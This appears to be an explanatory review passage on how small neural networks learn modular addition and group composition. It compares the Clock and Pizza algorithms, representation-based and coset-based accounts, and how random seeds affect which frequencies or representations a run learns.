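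A simple theory shows how easy patterns could form on schedule while harder ones form at scattered times. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a model that has to find the one useful token among T tokens and learn what to do with it. Let w measure how well the model has learned to use the token, and let a be the token's lead in attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

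dw/dt = (1 + a) / τ and da/dt = w / τ, where τ = √d × T

Here d is the width of the token vectors. At first only w grows. Once w is above zero, a also starts to grow, and each speeds up the other, so the improvement comes suddenly after a long wait. A longer context increases τ and lengthens the wait. The wait is shorter if the useful token appears several times in the context.

Different starting values of w and a can represent different random seeds in these equations, which contain no seed themselves. If 1 + w + a starts twice as large in one run as in another, the first run improves earlier by τ × ln 2, or about 0.7τ. For an easy pattern with a τ of 500 training steps, the gap is about 350 steps, which could fall between two Pythia checkpoints and be missed. For a hard pattern with a τ of 20,000 steps, the gap is about 14,000 steps.

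If this explanation is right, the time at which previous-token attention appears should vary between seeds about as much as the time at which copying appears, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much wider variation for copying would suggest another source of chance, such as the need for several heads to learn matching patterns.

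## Modular addition: one task, several learned algorithms

Runs that have all learned a task can still solve it in different ways. This is hard to study in language models because nobody can fully explain how any of them does even a simple task. The main exception is small networks trained on modular addition. Researchers can write down the formulas these networks compute and compare whole algorithms across runs instead of individual heads.

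In modular addition, the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12 and 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives each number as a separate token, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6, and scores each of the p possible answers. Researchers usually train it on some of the pairs (a, b) and test it on the rest.

### Numbers as angles

Counting up from 0 modulo p returns to 0 after p steps, like walking round a circle. A network can use this by placing the number t at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of trips round the circle in counting from 0 to p. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers sit 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns make no difference because they lead back to the same point. If p is an odd prime,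 every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 gives all p numbers their own places on the circle, but in a different order. The remaining frequencies up to p − 1 give mirror images of these arrangements.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found such circles in one-layer transformers with four attention heads. The experiments used p = 113 and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs. The networks memorised the training pairs early, but reached nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement, known as grokking, did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so weight decay gradually favours them.

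### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network uses the circles, a method that later became known as the Clock algorithm. For one frequency, it has three steps:

1. Represent the inputs as (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply the coordinates to get the angle of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
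3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc, which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Most operations in a transformer add vectors, but the second step has to multiply two inputs. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it copies by its attention weights. Suppose a head gives a the weight ½ + δ and b the weight ½ − δ, where δ = m(cos wa − cos wb) for some constant m. If it copies cos wa from one token and cos wb from the other, its output is

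½(cos wa + cos wb) + m(cos wa − cos wb)²

Expanding the square gives a term with cos wa cos wb, one of the products the algorithm needs. In the main run, two heads multiplied in roughly this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads had opposite attention patterns at frequency 42, and together they mainly amplified the inputs. The MLP did the remaining computation.

One frequency is rarely enough, because wrong answers can score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14 with p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 still scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. The main run added up five frequencies, which explained 95 per cent of the variance in its scores.

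### Five seeds and their frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more runs with other seeds and found the same trigonometric formulas in all of them, but at different frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

In each of the four extra runs, removing the key frequencies made the network worse than random guessing, while removing all the others improved it. Only three key frequencies appear in two runs each, and none appears in more than two. If each run had drawn its key frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect 2.8 matches in total across all pairs of runs.

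No frequency is better suited to the task than any other. If we rename every number t as 3t modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a circle of frequency 3 becomes a circle of frequency 1. The starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every number, so all frequencies are equally likely before the seed is set. To this extent, the choice of frequency is like the numbering of heads within a layer. But renaming doesn't change how many frequencies a network uses, so it can't turn seed 2, which has three, into the main run, which has five.

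Runs with different frequencies can agree on every answer and still give very different scores to the wrong answers. Cosine waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of p values. Two runs that followed the Clock formula exactly and shared no frequency would therefore have uncorrelated scores.

### How the seed picks a frequency

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) studied which frequencies survive training in networks with trainable embeddings and an MLP but no attention. Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency, and training usually keeps three to five. To separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the other random choices, Ding and colleagues fixed the starting embeddings and trained 50 runs with new MLP weights and new training pairs, then repeated this for ten sets of embeddings. A frequency's initial strength correlated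 at 0.85 with how often it survived. When they strengthened one frequency well above the rest, it survived in nearly every run.

The starting embeddings therefore strongly influence the outcome but do not determine it. Ding and colleagues also used a frequency's initial strength and early growth to predict whether it would survive, with 83.8 per cent accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because, if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, a rule that always predicts failure would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, unless they first balanced the numbers of surviving and failing frequencies.

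Some architectures use every available frequency, so the seed doesn't affect which frequencies the network learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons and no trainable embeddings at p = 23, and it used all 11 frequencies. The starting weights determined only which neuron learned which frequency. In their mathematical analysis, the frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that comes to dominate tends to be the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a network with a single neuron has a positive probability of starting with weights that prevent it from settling on one frequency.

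### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with p = 59 and fixed every attention weight at the same value, so that the heads could add the two inputs but not multiply them. The network still learned the task and used circles, but it combined them with a different method, which the paper calls Pizza.

Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint has the coordinates

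x = (cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

y = (sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can identify this line by taking absolute values, which an MLP can do easily: |x| is the sum of the positive parts of x and −x. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, setting t = w(a + b)/2 gives

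|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last step is the same as in Clock, so the two algorithms score an answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a clock face, with p = 12 and 30 degrees per number, it has these effects:

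| Sum | Pizza factor | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 3 = 11 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is its centre. The pairs 7 and 1 and 9 and 3 have the same midpoint, although their sums are different. Pizza gives every possible answer the same score for all three pairs.

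Pizza therefore needs several frequencies for a reason that doesn't apply to Clock. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the Pizza factor is 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at 3 and 0.34 at 44. The network's accuracy was 99.7 per cent with its three main circles, but 32.8 per cent when the researchers left it with only one. With one circle, it failed completely on pairs with certain differences.

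More Pizza circles wouldn't fully solve the problem for p = 12, because odd frequencies always put 8 and 2 opposite each other, and even frequencies give the answers 10 and 4 the same position. But each main circle in the trained network came with a second one at twice the frequency, which would solve it because opposite numbers share a position there. With 60 degrees per number, 8 and 2 are both at 120 degrees. Zhong and colleagues' formula for these circles scores an answer c by −cos(30c − 120), in degrees, which is highest at c = 10. These extra circles contributed little in the trained network, probably because p was odd and no two numbers were exactly opposite.

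### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify large numbers of networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, tests whether small changes to the two input vectors affect a score in the same way. For each combination of a, b and c in a sample, it takes the cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two inputs, then averages the results. Pizza adds the inputs first, so its gradients match and the measure is close to 1. Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one input depends on the other.

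Distance irrelevance tests how much the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread here is the standard deviation. In Pizza, the correct answer's score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on the difference between the inputs, so the measure is close to 0. In a perfect Clock network, the correct answer always scores 1, so both spreads are zero and the measure is undefined. In practice, Clock networks are slightly imperfect, and the measure reflects small variations in the score that depend little on the difference between the inputs.

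The constant-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. A standard transformer had 0.33 and 0.85, as expected of a Clock network. With one circle left in place, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent, which confirmed that this network was a Pizza network.

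### Between Clock and Pizza

To find out where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues blended learned and constant attention:

attention used = r × learned attention + (1 − r) × constant attention

"The Clock and the Pizza" describes many networks trained with the attention rate r drawn at random between 0 and 1. Most networks learned the Pizza algorithm at low rates and the Clock algorithm at high rates. Wider networks needed a higher rate before Clock became the more common. The paper suggests that extra width makes the linear layers more powerful but helps attention less, since an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is.

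Some networks fell between the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks use some circles for Clock and others for Pizza. A network can run several copies of one algorithm in parallel, as the Pizza network with three main circles did.

These plots leave out most of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues kept only those whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks use for future work. A new seed might therefore produce an algorithm that is neither Clock nor Pizza.

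### What the architecture decides and what the seed decides

A network with constant attention cannot do the multiplication that Clock does in its attention heads, whatever the seed. The seed's effect is harder to isolate in the transition from Pizza to Clock, because the networks in the plots differed in attention rate, and in some experiments width, as well as random initialization. If networks at two neighbouring points use different algorithms, either the settings or the seed could be responsible.

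Only comparisons between runs with the same settings can isolate the effect of the seed. Zhong and colleagues report one such case, at full attention and a width of 1,024. "After several tries", they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.16 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza network. A network with full attention can therefore learn the Pizza algorithm, but they do not say how many runs they tried or what the other runs learned.

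Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures at p = 59, including transformers with full attention and with constant attention. The full-attention networks all used the same settings, but their results on the two measures varied widely and overlapped substantially with those of the constant-attention networks. A run's result therefore depends on chance as well as on the architecture, which shifts the distribution. Clock and Pizza may be better understood as ends of a scale than as separate outcomes.

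Differences in when training stops may add to this variation. Zhong and colleagues followed one full-attention network through training and saw an early Pizza-like pattern gradually fade. A run that looks more like Pizza might therefore be at an earlier stage than the others. Comparing checkpoints from many runs could test this.

### A tiny change in the starting weights

A different seed changes every starting weight, but much smaller changes can also affect the trained network. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added random noise of different sizes to one set of starting weights for a modular addition network and trained each version. Noise with a standard deviation of just 10⁻⁶ produced a network that was quite different from the second layer to the output. Its modules, groups of connected neurons that each handle part of the task, stayed mostly in the same places.

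Liu and colleagues suggest that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different solution. The solutions they found still had a similar overall structure. The original network combined the outputs of three modules by majority vote, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Networks trained from other seeds also usually had an odd number of modules, which would suit majority voting.

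This sensitivity is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that the starting embeddings largely predict which frequencies survive. Noise of 10⁻⁶ hardly changes the relative strengths of the frequencies, so it could leave the same circles in place while changing how later layers combine them.

It is less clear how far the result applies to transformers. Liu and colleagues used an MLP with an unusual training method, which penalises long connections and regularly swaps neurons to shorten them. A tiny difference in the weights could change whether two neurons are swapped, and ordinary training doesn't swap neurons. Liu and colleagues also compared the networks by looking at diagrams of their connections rather than measuring the differences.

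### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are both versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For p = 12, the smaller moduli can be 3 and 4:

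1. Modulo 3, the numbers 8 and 6 become 2 and 0, so the answer leaves a remainder of 2. It must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
2. Modulo 4, they become 0 and 2, so the answer again leaves a remainder of 2. It must be 2, 6 or 10.
3. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 = 2.

Circles can do the same thing. At frequency 4, consecutive numbers are 120 degrees apart, so the 12 numbers share three positions according to their remainder modulo 3. At frequency 3, they share four positions according to their remainder modulo 4. If a Clock network adds the scores from these two circles, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1, compared with 1 and 0.87 on the ordinary clock face alone.

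This exact method requires frequencies that share a factor with p, so it can't work when p is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on a circle instead of at the same point. With frequency 11, numbers that differ by 6 land on the same point when p = 66, but about 5 degrees apart when p = 67. A neuron that responds strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 6 and 12, so it detects an approximate version of "divisible by 6". Each frequency rules out some wrong answers, and together they leave only the right one.

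The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds the Clock scores of m randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for p = 113, about as many as Nanda and colleagues' runs used. For p near one million, 12 would be enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, both in MLPs and in transformers with constant or full attention.

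### What the reply settles

McCracken and colleagues' experiments support a shared method at this level. In every architecture they tested, most first-layer neurons responded to a and b with simple waves of one frequency, and replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100 per cent. The theory also makes predictions that could have failed. Its logarithmic rule doesn't describe one-layer networks without trainable embeddings, which use all the available frequencies, so the researchers limit the rule to deeper networks and those with trainable embeddings.

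The exact Chinese remainder method fits the networks less closely. With p = 66, networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with p, but they often learned only one of these alongside several that share no factor with p. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. The networks apparently learn to combine partial information, and the exact Chinese remainder method is a special case of this.

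Clock and Pizza still differ in some senses. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ greatly, and compare them to implementations of a standard search algorithm that use different data structures. Their abstract description leaves out whether a network performs poorly on opposite numbers, which is the main practical difference between Clock and Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the pure Clock does not occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency in one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in Pizza do. In a pure Clock, they would lie on a circle. Across Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own networks, the neurons of both kinds of transformer also tended to respond most strongly when a and b were equal, as expected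 for Pizza.

The evidence is strong for the first step of the computation but weaker for the claim that both kinds of network do the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in full-attention networks also receive a wave in a + b, which requires a product of the two inputs. On gradient symmetricity, the statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.78. They call this distance small, but it is more than half the distance of 1.35 between MLPs that add their inputs and MLPs that keep them separate. Full-attention networks seem to do mostly what Pizza does, with some multiplication added.

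### Which description to compare

Nanda and colleagues' seeds 1 and 2 compute the same kind of formula but share no frequency. Whether they have learned the same thing depends on how much detail the comparison includes, and the useful amount depends on what a researcher wants to predict:

| Prediction | Description needed | Does it carry over to another seed? |
|---|---|---|
| How the number of frequencies grows with p | Several circles that each narrow down the answer | Yes, for deeper networks and those with trainable embeddings |
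| Which pairs fail if only one circle remains | How far the network resembles Clock or Pizza | Partly: the architecture sets the range, but runs vary within it |
| What happens if someone removes frequency 44 | The run's key frequencies | No, unless the architecture uses all frequencies |
| What happens if someone removes a particular neuron | The run's weights | No |

The first row fits the weak version of universality that Chughtai and colleagues describe, in which runs share principles but not details. Agreement on principles is easier to find because a description at that level omits much of what varies between runs. A claim that two runs use the same algorithm is therefore informative only if we also specify which differences would count against it.

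## Composition in finite groups: a shared method with different ingredients

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c always equals a(bc). In modular addition with a prime p, all frequencies are interchangeable, so it matters little which ones a run learns. Many other groups are a harder test of universality because they offer a network building blocks of different sizes, which are not interchangeable.

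### Reordering three objects

There are six ways to reorder three objects in a row. One leaves them in place, three swap two of the objects, and two move all three in a cycle. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and ab means doing b first, then a. The order matters. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B C A, but doing these in the opposite order gives C A B.

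In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a of a group so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The simplest useful one for this group is the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers, −1 for each swap and 1 for the other three elements. Two swaps in a row either cancel out or make a cycle, and both results are assigned 1, which matches (−1) × (−1) = 1. Another representation uses 2 × 2 matrices that describe movements of an equilateral triangle. If the three places are the triangle's corners, the cycles rotate it by 120 or 240 degrees and the swaps reflect it.

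### Scoring answers by a trace

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained to combine group elements use such matrices in three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

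The three matrices multiply to ρ(abc⁻¹). For the right answer, c = ab, this is the identity matrix, whose trace equals its dimension d. No element has a higher trace. Some power of every element in a finite group is the identity, so the d eigenvalues of its matrix all have absolute value 1, and they add up to d only if each is 1. A wrong answer can still tie with the right one if the representation also maps abc⁻¹ to the identity matrix.

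Let a swap the first two places and b swap the last two. The right answer is a cycle, and the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | abc⁻¹ | Sign | Two-dimensional | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right cycle | Identity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The other cycle | A cycle | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No change | A cycle | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the three swaps | A swap | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sign representation leaves three answers tied. The two-dimensional representation scores the right answer highest, 2 above the swaps, which come next. Adding the two representations' scores raises the lead over the next-best answer to 3, because the sign representation lowers the swaps' scores. A network can therefore benefit from a representation that cannot solve the task alone.

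The Clock algorithm is a special case. For modular addition, the matrix for a number t is a rotation by the angle wt, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock score.

### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the reorderings of five and of six objects, and the 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps. For each group, they trained a one-layer transformer and a network with one hidden layer and no attention, each with four random seeds.

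They studied one plain network in most detail. It learned to combine the 120 reorderings of five objects after training on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs. Besides the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to everything, this group has six basic (irreducible) representations, with dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The one-dimensional representation is again the sign. The standard representation is the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, with five evenly spaced corners. Multiplying its matrices by the sign gives the other four-dimensional representation, sign-standard.

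The traces of two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with the best combination of these traces lowered the test loss by 70 per cent, so the remaining variance was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the standard matrix of ab from the hidden layer, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.79 of random guessing.

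The evidence is thinner for the second step, the multiplication. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance. The separate matrices of a and b accounted for 77 per cent, and 12 per cent remained unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues showed how the network multiplies signs. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and for two signs s and t,

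st = ½ [ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)]

They expected larger matrices to work in a similar way but did not show how.

### Ingredients that vary with the seed

The same description fitted all seven groups and both architectures. In every case, the representations a network used explained at least 93 per cent of the variance in its embeddings, averaged over the four seeds. But the choice of representations varied from seed to seed.

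Chughtai and colleagues measured this variation by training the plain network on permutations of five objects with 50 different seeds. The networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They learned sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most runs used two representations, but some used more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than plain networks, although they had more parameters.

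Simplicity explained only part of the pattern. The researchers had expected networks to stop at four dimensions, the smallest size that can distinguish all 120 elements, but many runs learned five-dimensional representations. They had also expected the two four-dimensional representations, standard and sign-standard, to be equally common, but they were not. If anything, sign-standard is better, because both give the right answer a score of 4, while the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 2 under standard and only 1 under sign-standard.

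Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the results support weak universality, since every network used the same kind of algorithm, and count against strong universality, since the ingredients differed. The number of ingredients per run is less certain than their presence, because a representation counted if its traces had a correlation above 0.005 with the output scores, far below the 0.51 and 0.77 for the two in the main network. The ingredients found can also depend on when training stops, because some smaller networks dropped the sign representation late in training and learned a larger one.

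### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same plain network on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In their account, the neurons encode which object goes where.

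The account relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group. For example, the two reorderings of three objects that keep the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. In this example, the cosets are three pairs of reorderings, which send the object in place 1 to place 1, place 2 and place 3 respectively.

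Suppose a neuron has to detect whether ab sends the object in place 1 to place 3. First b moves it to some place j. Then a fills place 3 with the object from some place i. The product sends 1 to 3 exactly when i = j. The network can give the three places the values 2, 0 and −2, and let the neuron take the value of i minus the value of j:

| | b sends 1 to place 1 | b sends 1 to place 2 | b sends 1 to place 3 |
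|---|---|---|---|
| a fills place 3 from place 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a fills place 3 from place 2 | 0 (−2 before ReLU) | 0 | 2 |
| a fills place 3 from place 3 | 0 (−4 before ReLU) | 0 (−2 before ReLU) | 0 |

A positive output rules out every answer that sends 1 to 3. The ReLU outputs zero for half of the mismatches, so the network needs other neurons to detect them. With neurons for all nine combinations of start and destination for three objects, or all 25 for five, it can rule out every wrong answer.

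This method is hard to distinguish from matrix multiplication by the output scores alone. For the triangle representation and its larger counterparts, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. With three objects, the right answer matches ab on all three, an answer one swap away matches on one, and an answer one cycle away matches on none, so the traces are 2, 0 and −1. A network that counts shared cosets therefore reproduces the traces.

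The neurons provide better evidence. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they looked for the subgroup whose cosets best explained its input. They scored the fit by summing the input's variance within each coset and dividing by its total variance, so a score of 0 means the input depends only on the coset. Over 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

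They also altered the networks in ways that the coset account makes clear predictions about. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input, which breaks the cancellation when i = j, but stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both, which preserves it. The loss fell further when they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect mismatches in both directions.

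### Accuracy guarantees as a test

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not explain, and got results in the same direction. They argue that both accounts correctly describe single neurons but not how the neurons combine. The matrix account does not specify how the hidden layer multiplies, and the coset account does not specify which values the neurons use, so one neuron could use any three different numbers and the next neuron another three.

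In the circuit that Wu and colleagues propose, all the neurons share one set of values, which are the positions of the triangle's corners along one fixed direction. The corners also determine the output weights. A neuron that detects "1 to 3" subtracts its full output from the score of each answer that sends 1 to 3, and adds half its output to the score of every other answer.

With the values 2, 0 and −2, the nine neurons together give the right answer a score of 4 for any a and b. The three answers one swap away get 1, 1 and −2, and the two answers one cycle away get −2 each. The average scores for the three kinds of answer are therefore 4, 0 and −2, exactly twice the traces. The circuit combines cosets with a representation, which is why the traces fit the output so well.

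To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible error.

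In their own account, the lead is the same for every pair, so the second step needs to check only one pair. They applied the programs to 100 networks trained on five objects. Their account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For most of the others, the guarantee was close to zero. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, although all 100 were almost perfectly accurate.

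A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it leaves open, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. The failures of their own account are more informative because they could trace many of them to specific causes. In some networks, the neurons of a circuit did not share a direction, and in others, some of the required neurons were missing. Networks of the first kind had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Whether a run forms the clean circuit therefore seems to depend partly on chance.

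### Why the standard representation usually wins

The circuit may also explain why networks prefer standard to sign-standard. It needs a neuron for every pair of corners, so the standard representation, with five corners, needs at least 25 neurons, while sign-standard, with at least ten, needs at least 100. Wu and colleagues found that this count predicts the order of popularity of the representations in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs, while dimension does not. But a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason, because Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no clear effect on which representations the networks learned.

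Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested the preference for standard over sign-standard with 20 runs that shared the same training pairs and differed only in their starting weights. Standard won in all 20, even when sign-standard had a slightly stronger start. Standard and sign-standard each normally start with about 13 per cent of the embedding. When the researchers raised sign-standard's starting share to 15 per cent, it won in three of ten runs, and at 18 per cent it won in all five. Ordinary random starts evidently do not vary enough to overcome the preference. The researchers describe its cause as unknown.

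The seed had a much larger effect on timing in these runs, which reached 95 per cent test accuracy anywhere between step 27,600 and step 160,500. For most of the time before then, the part of the output that followed the group's structure relied on the sign representation, which leaves 60 answers tied and so can't get more than one in 60 right. Twelve of the finished networks had more than 85 per cent of their embedding in the standard representation, but the other eight had only 33 to 57 per cent and still answered correctly. Those eight may have used additional representations, as some of Chughtai and colleagues' runs did.

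Jeong and colleagues also restricted what the embeddings could contain. When the embeddings held only five numbers for one family of cosets, such as where each reordering sends place 1, accuracy was 1.7 per cent. The coset account uses all 25 combinations of start and destination, so this result doesn't count against it. Those 25 records span 17 dimensions, the 16 of the standard representation plus a constant. When the embeddings held these 17 dimensions, all ten runs succeeded, typically after 150 steps instead of 64,050. For the embeddings, therefore, the matrices and the complete set of cosets describe the same information.

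Theory supports what the accounts agree on. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network that squares its inputs instead of using a ReLU. They prove that, while the outputs are still small, training drives each neuron to a single representation with probability one, and that the starting weights determine which one. The proof also gives neurons the general form that Wu and colleagues observed, with one direction shared by both inputs, but it does not require the corners.

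In He and colleagues' experiment with four objects, more neurons learned the higher-dimensional representations, which make up a larger share of a random starting vector. With five objects, the six-dimensional representation has a starting share of 30 per cent and the sign representation less than 1 per cent, yet Chughtai and colleagues' runs usually learned the sign representation and never the six-dimensional one. The starting share must matter less in Chughtai and colleagues' setting, perhaps because their networks saw only 40 per cent of the pairs and had to generalise, while He and colleagues trained on all of them.

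In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), networks learned representations one at a time, in an order that depended on how the researchers encoded the elements. Chughtai and colleagues' encoding treats all elements alike, which may leave more of the order to chance.

### When two runs count as the same

The three accounts can give different verdicts on the same pair of runs. Here are three possible pairs for five objects:

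| Difference between the runs | By representation | By coset | By Wu and colleagues' circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uses standard, the other sign-standard | Different | Different | Different |
| Both use cosets of the pentagon's symmetries, but with different five-dimensional representations | Different | Same | Different |
| Both use standard, but one lacks some of the neurons | Same | Same | Different |

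Stander and colleagues observed the second case and argue that such circuits behave identically, so comparing their representations exaggerates the difference. But if the output scores follow the traces, the circuits score some wrong answers differently. The right answer scores 5 with both representations, while an answer one swap away scores 1 with one and −1 with the other. The two runs would give the same answers, but with different margins over these wrong ones.

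Chughtai and colleagues' case against strong universality holds whichever mechanism the networks use, because they identified each run's representations from its output scores and found that these representations differed between runs. Their case for weak universality depends more on the mechanism, because it requires all runs to share an algorithm. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had neurons that each used one representation and responded to cosets, so the runs have much in common. But so far, researchers can fully explain how these neurons are combined in only about half of the networks.
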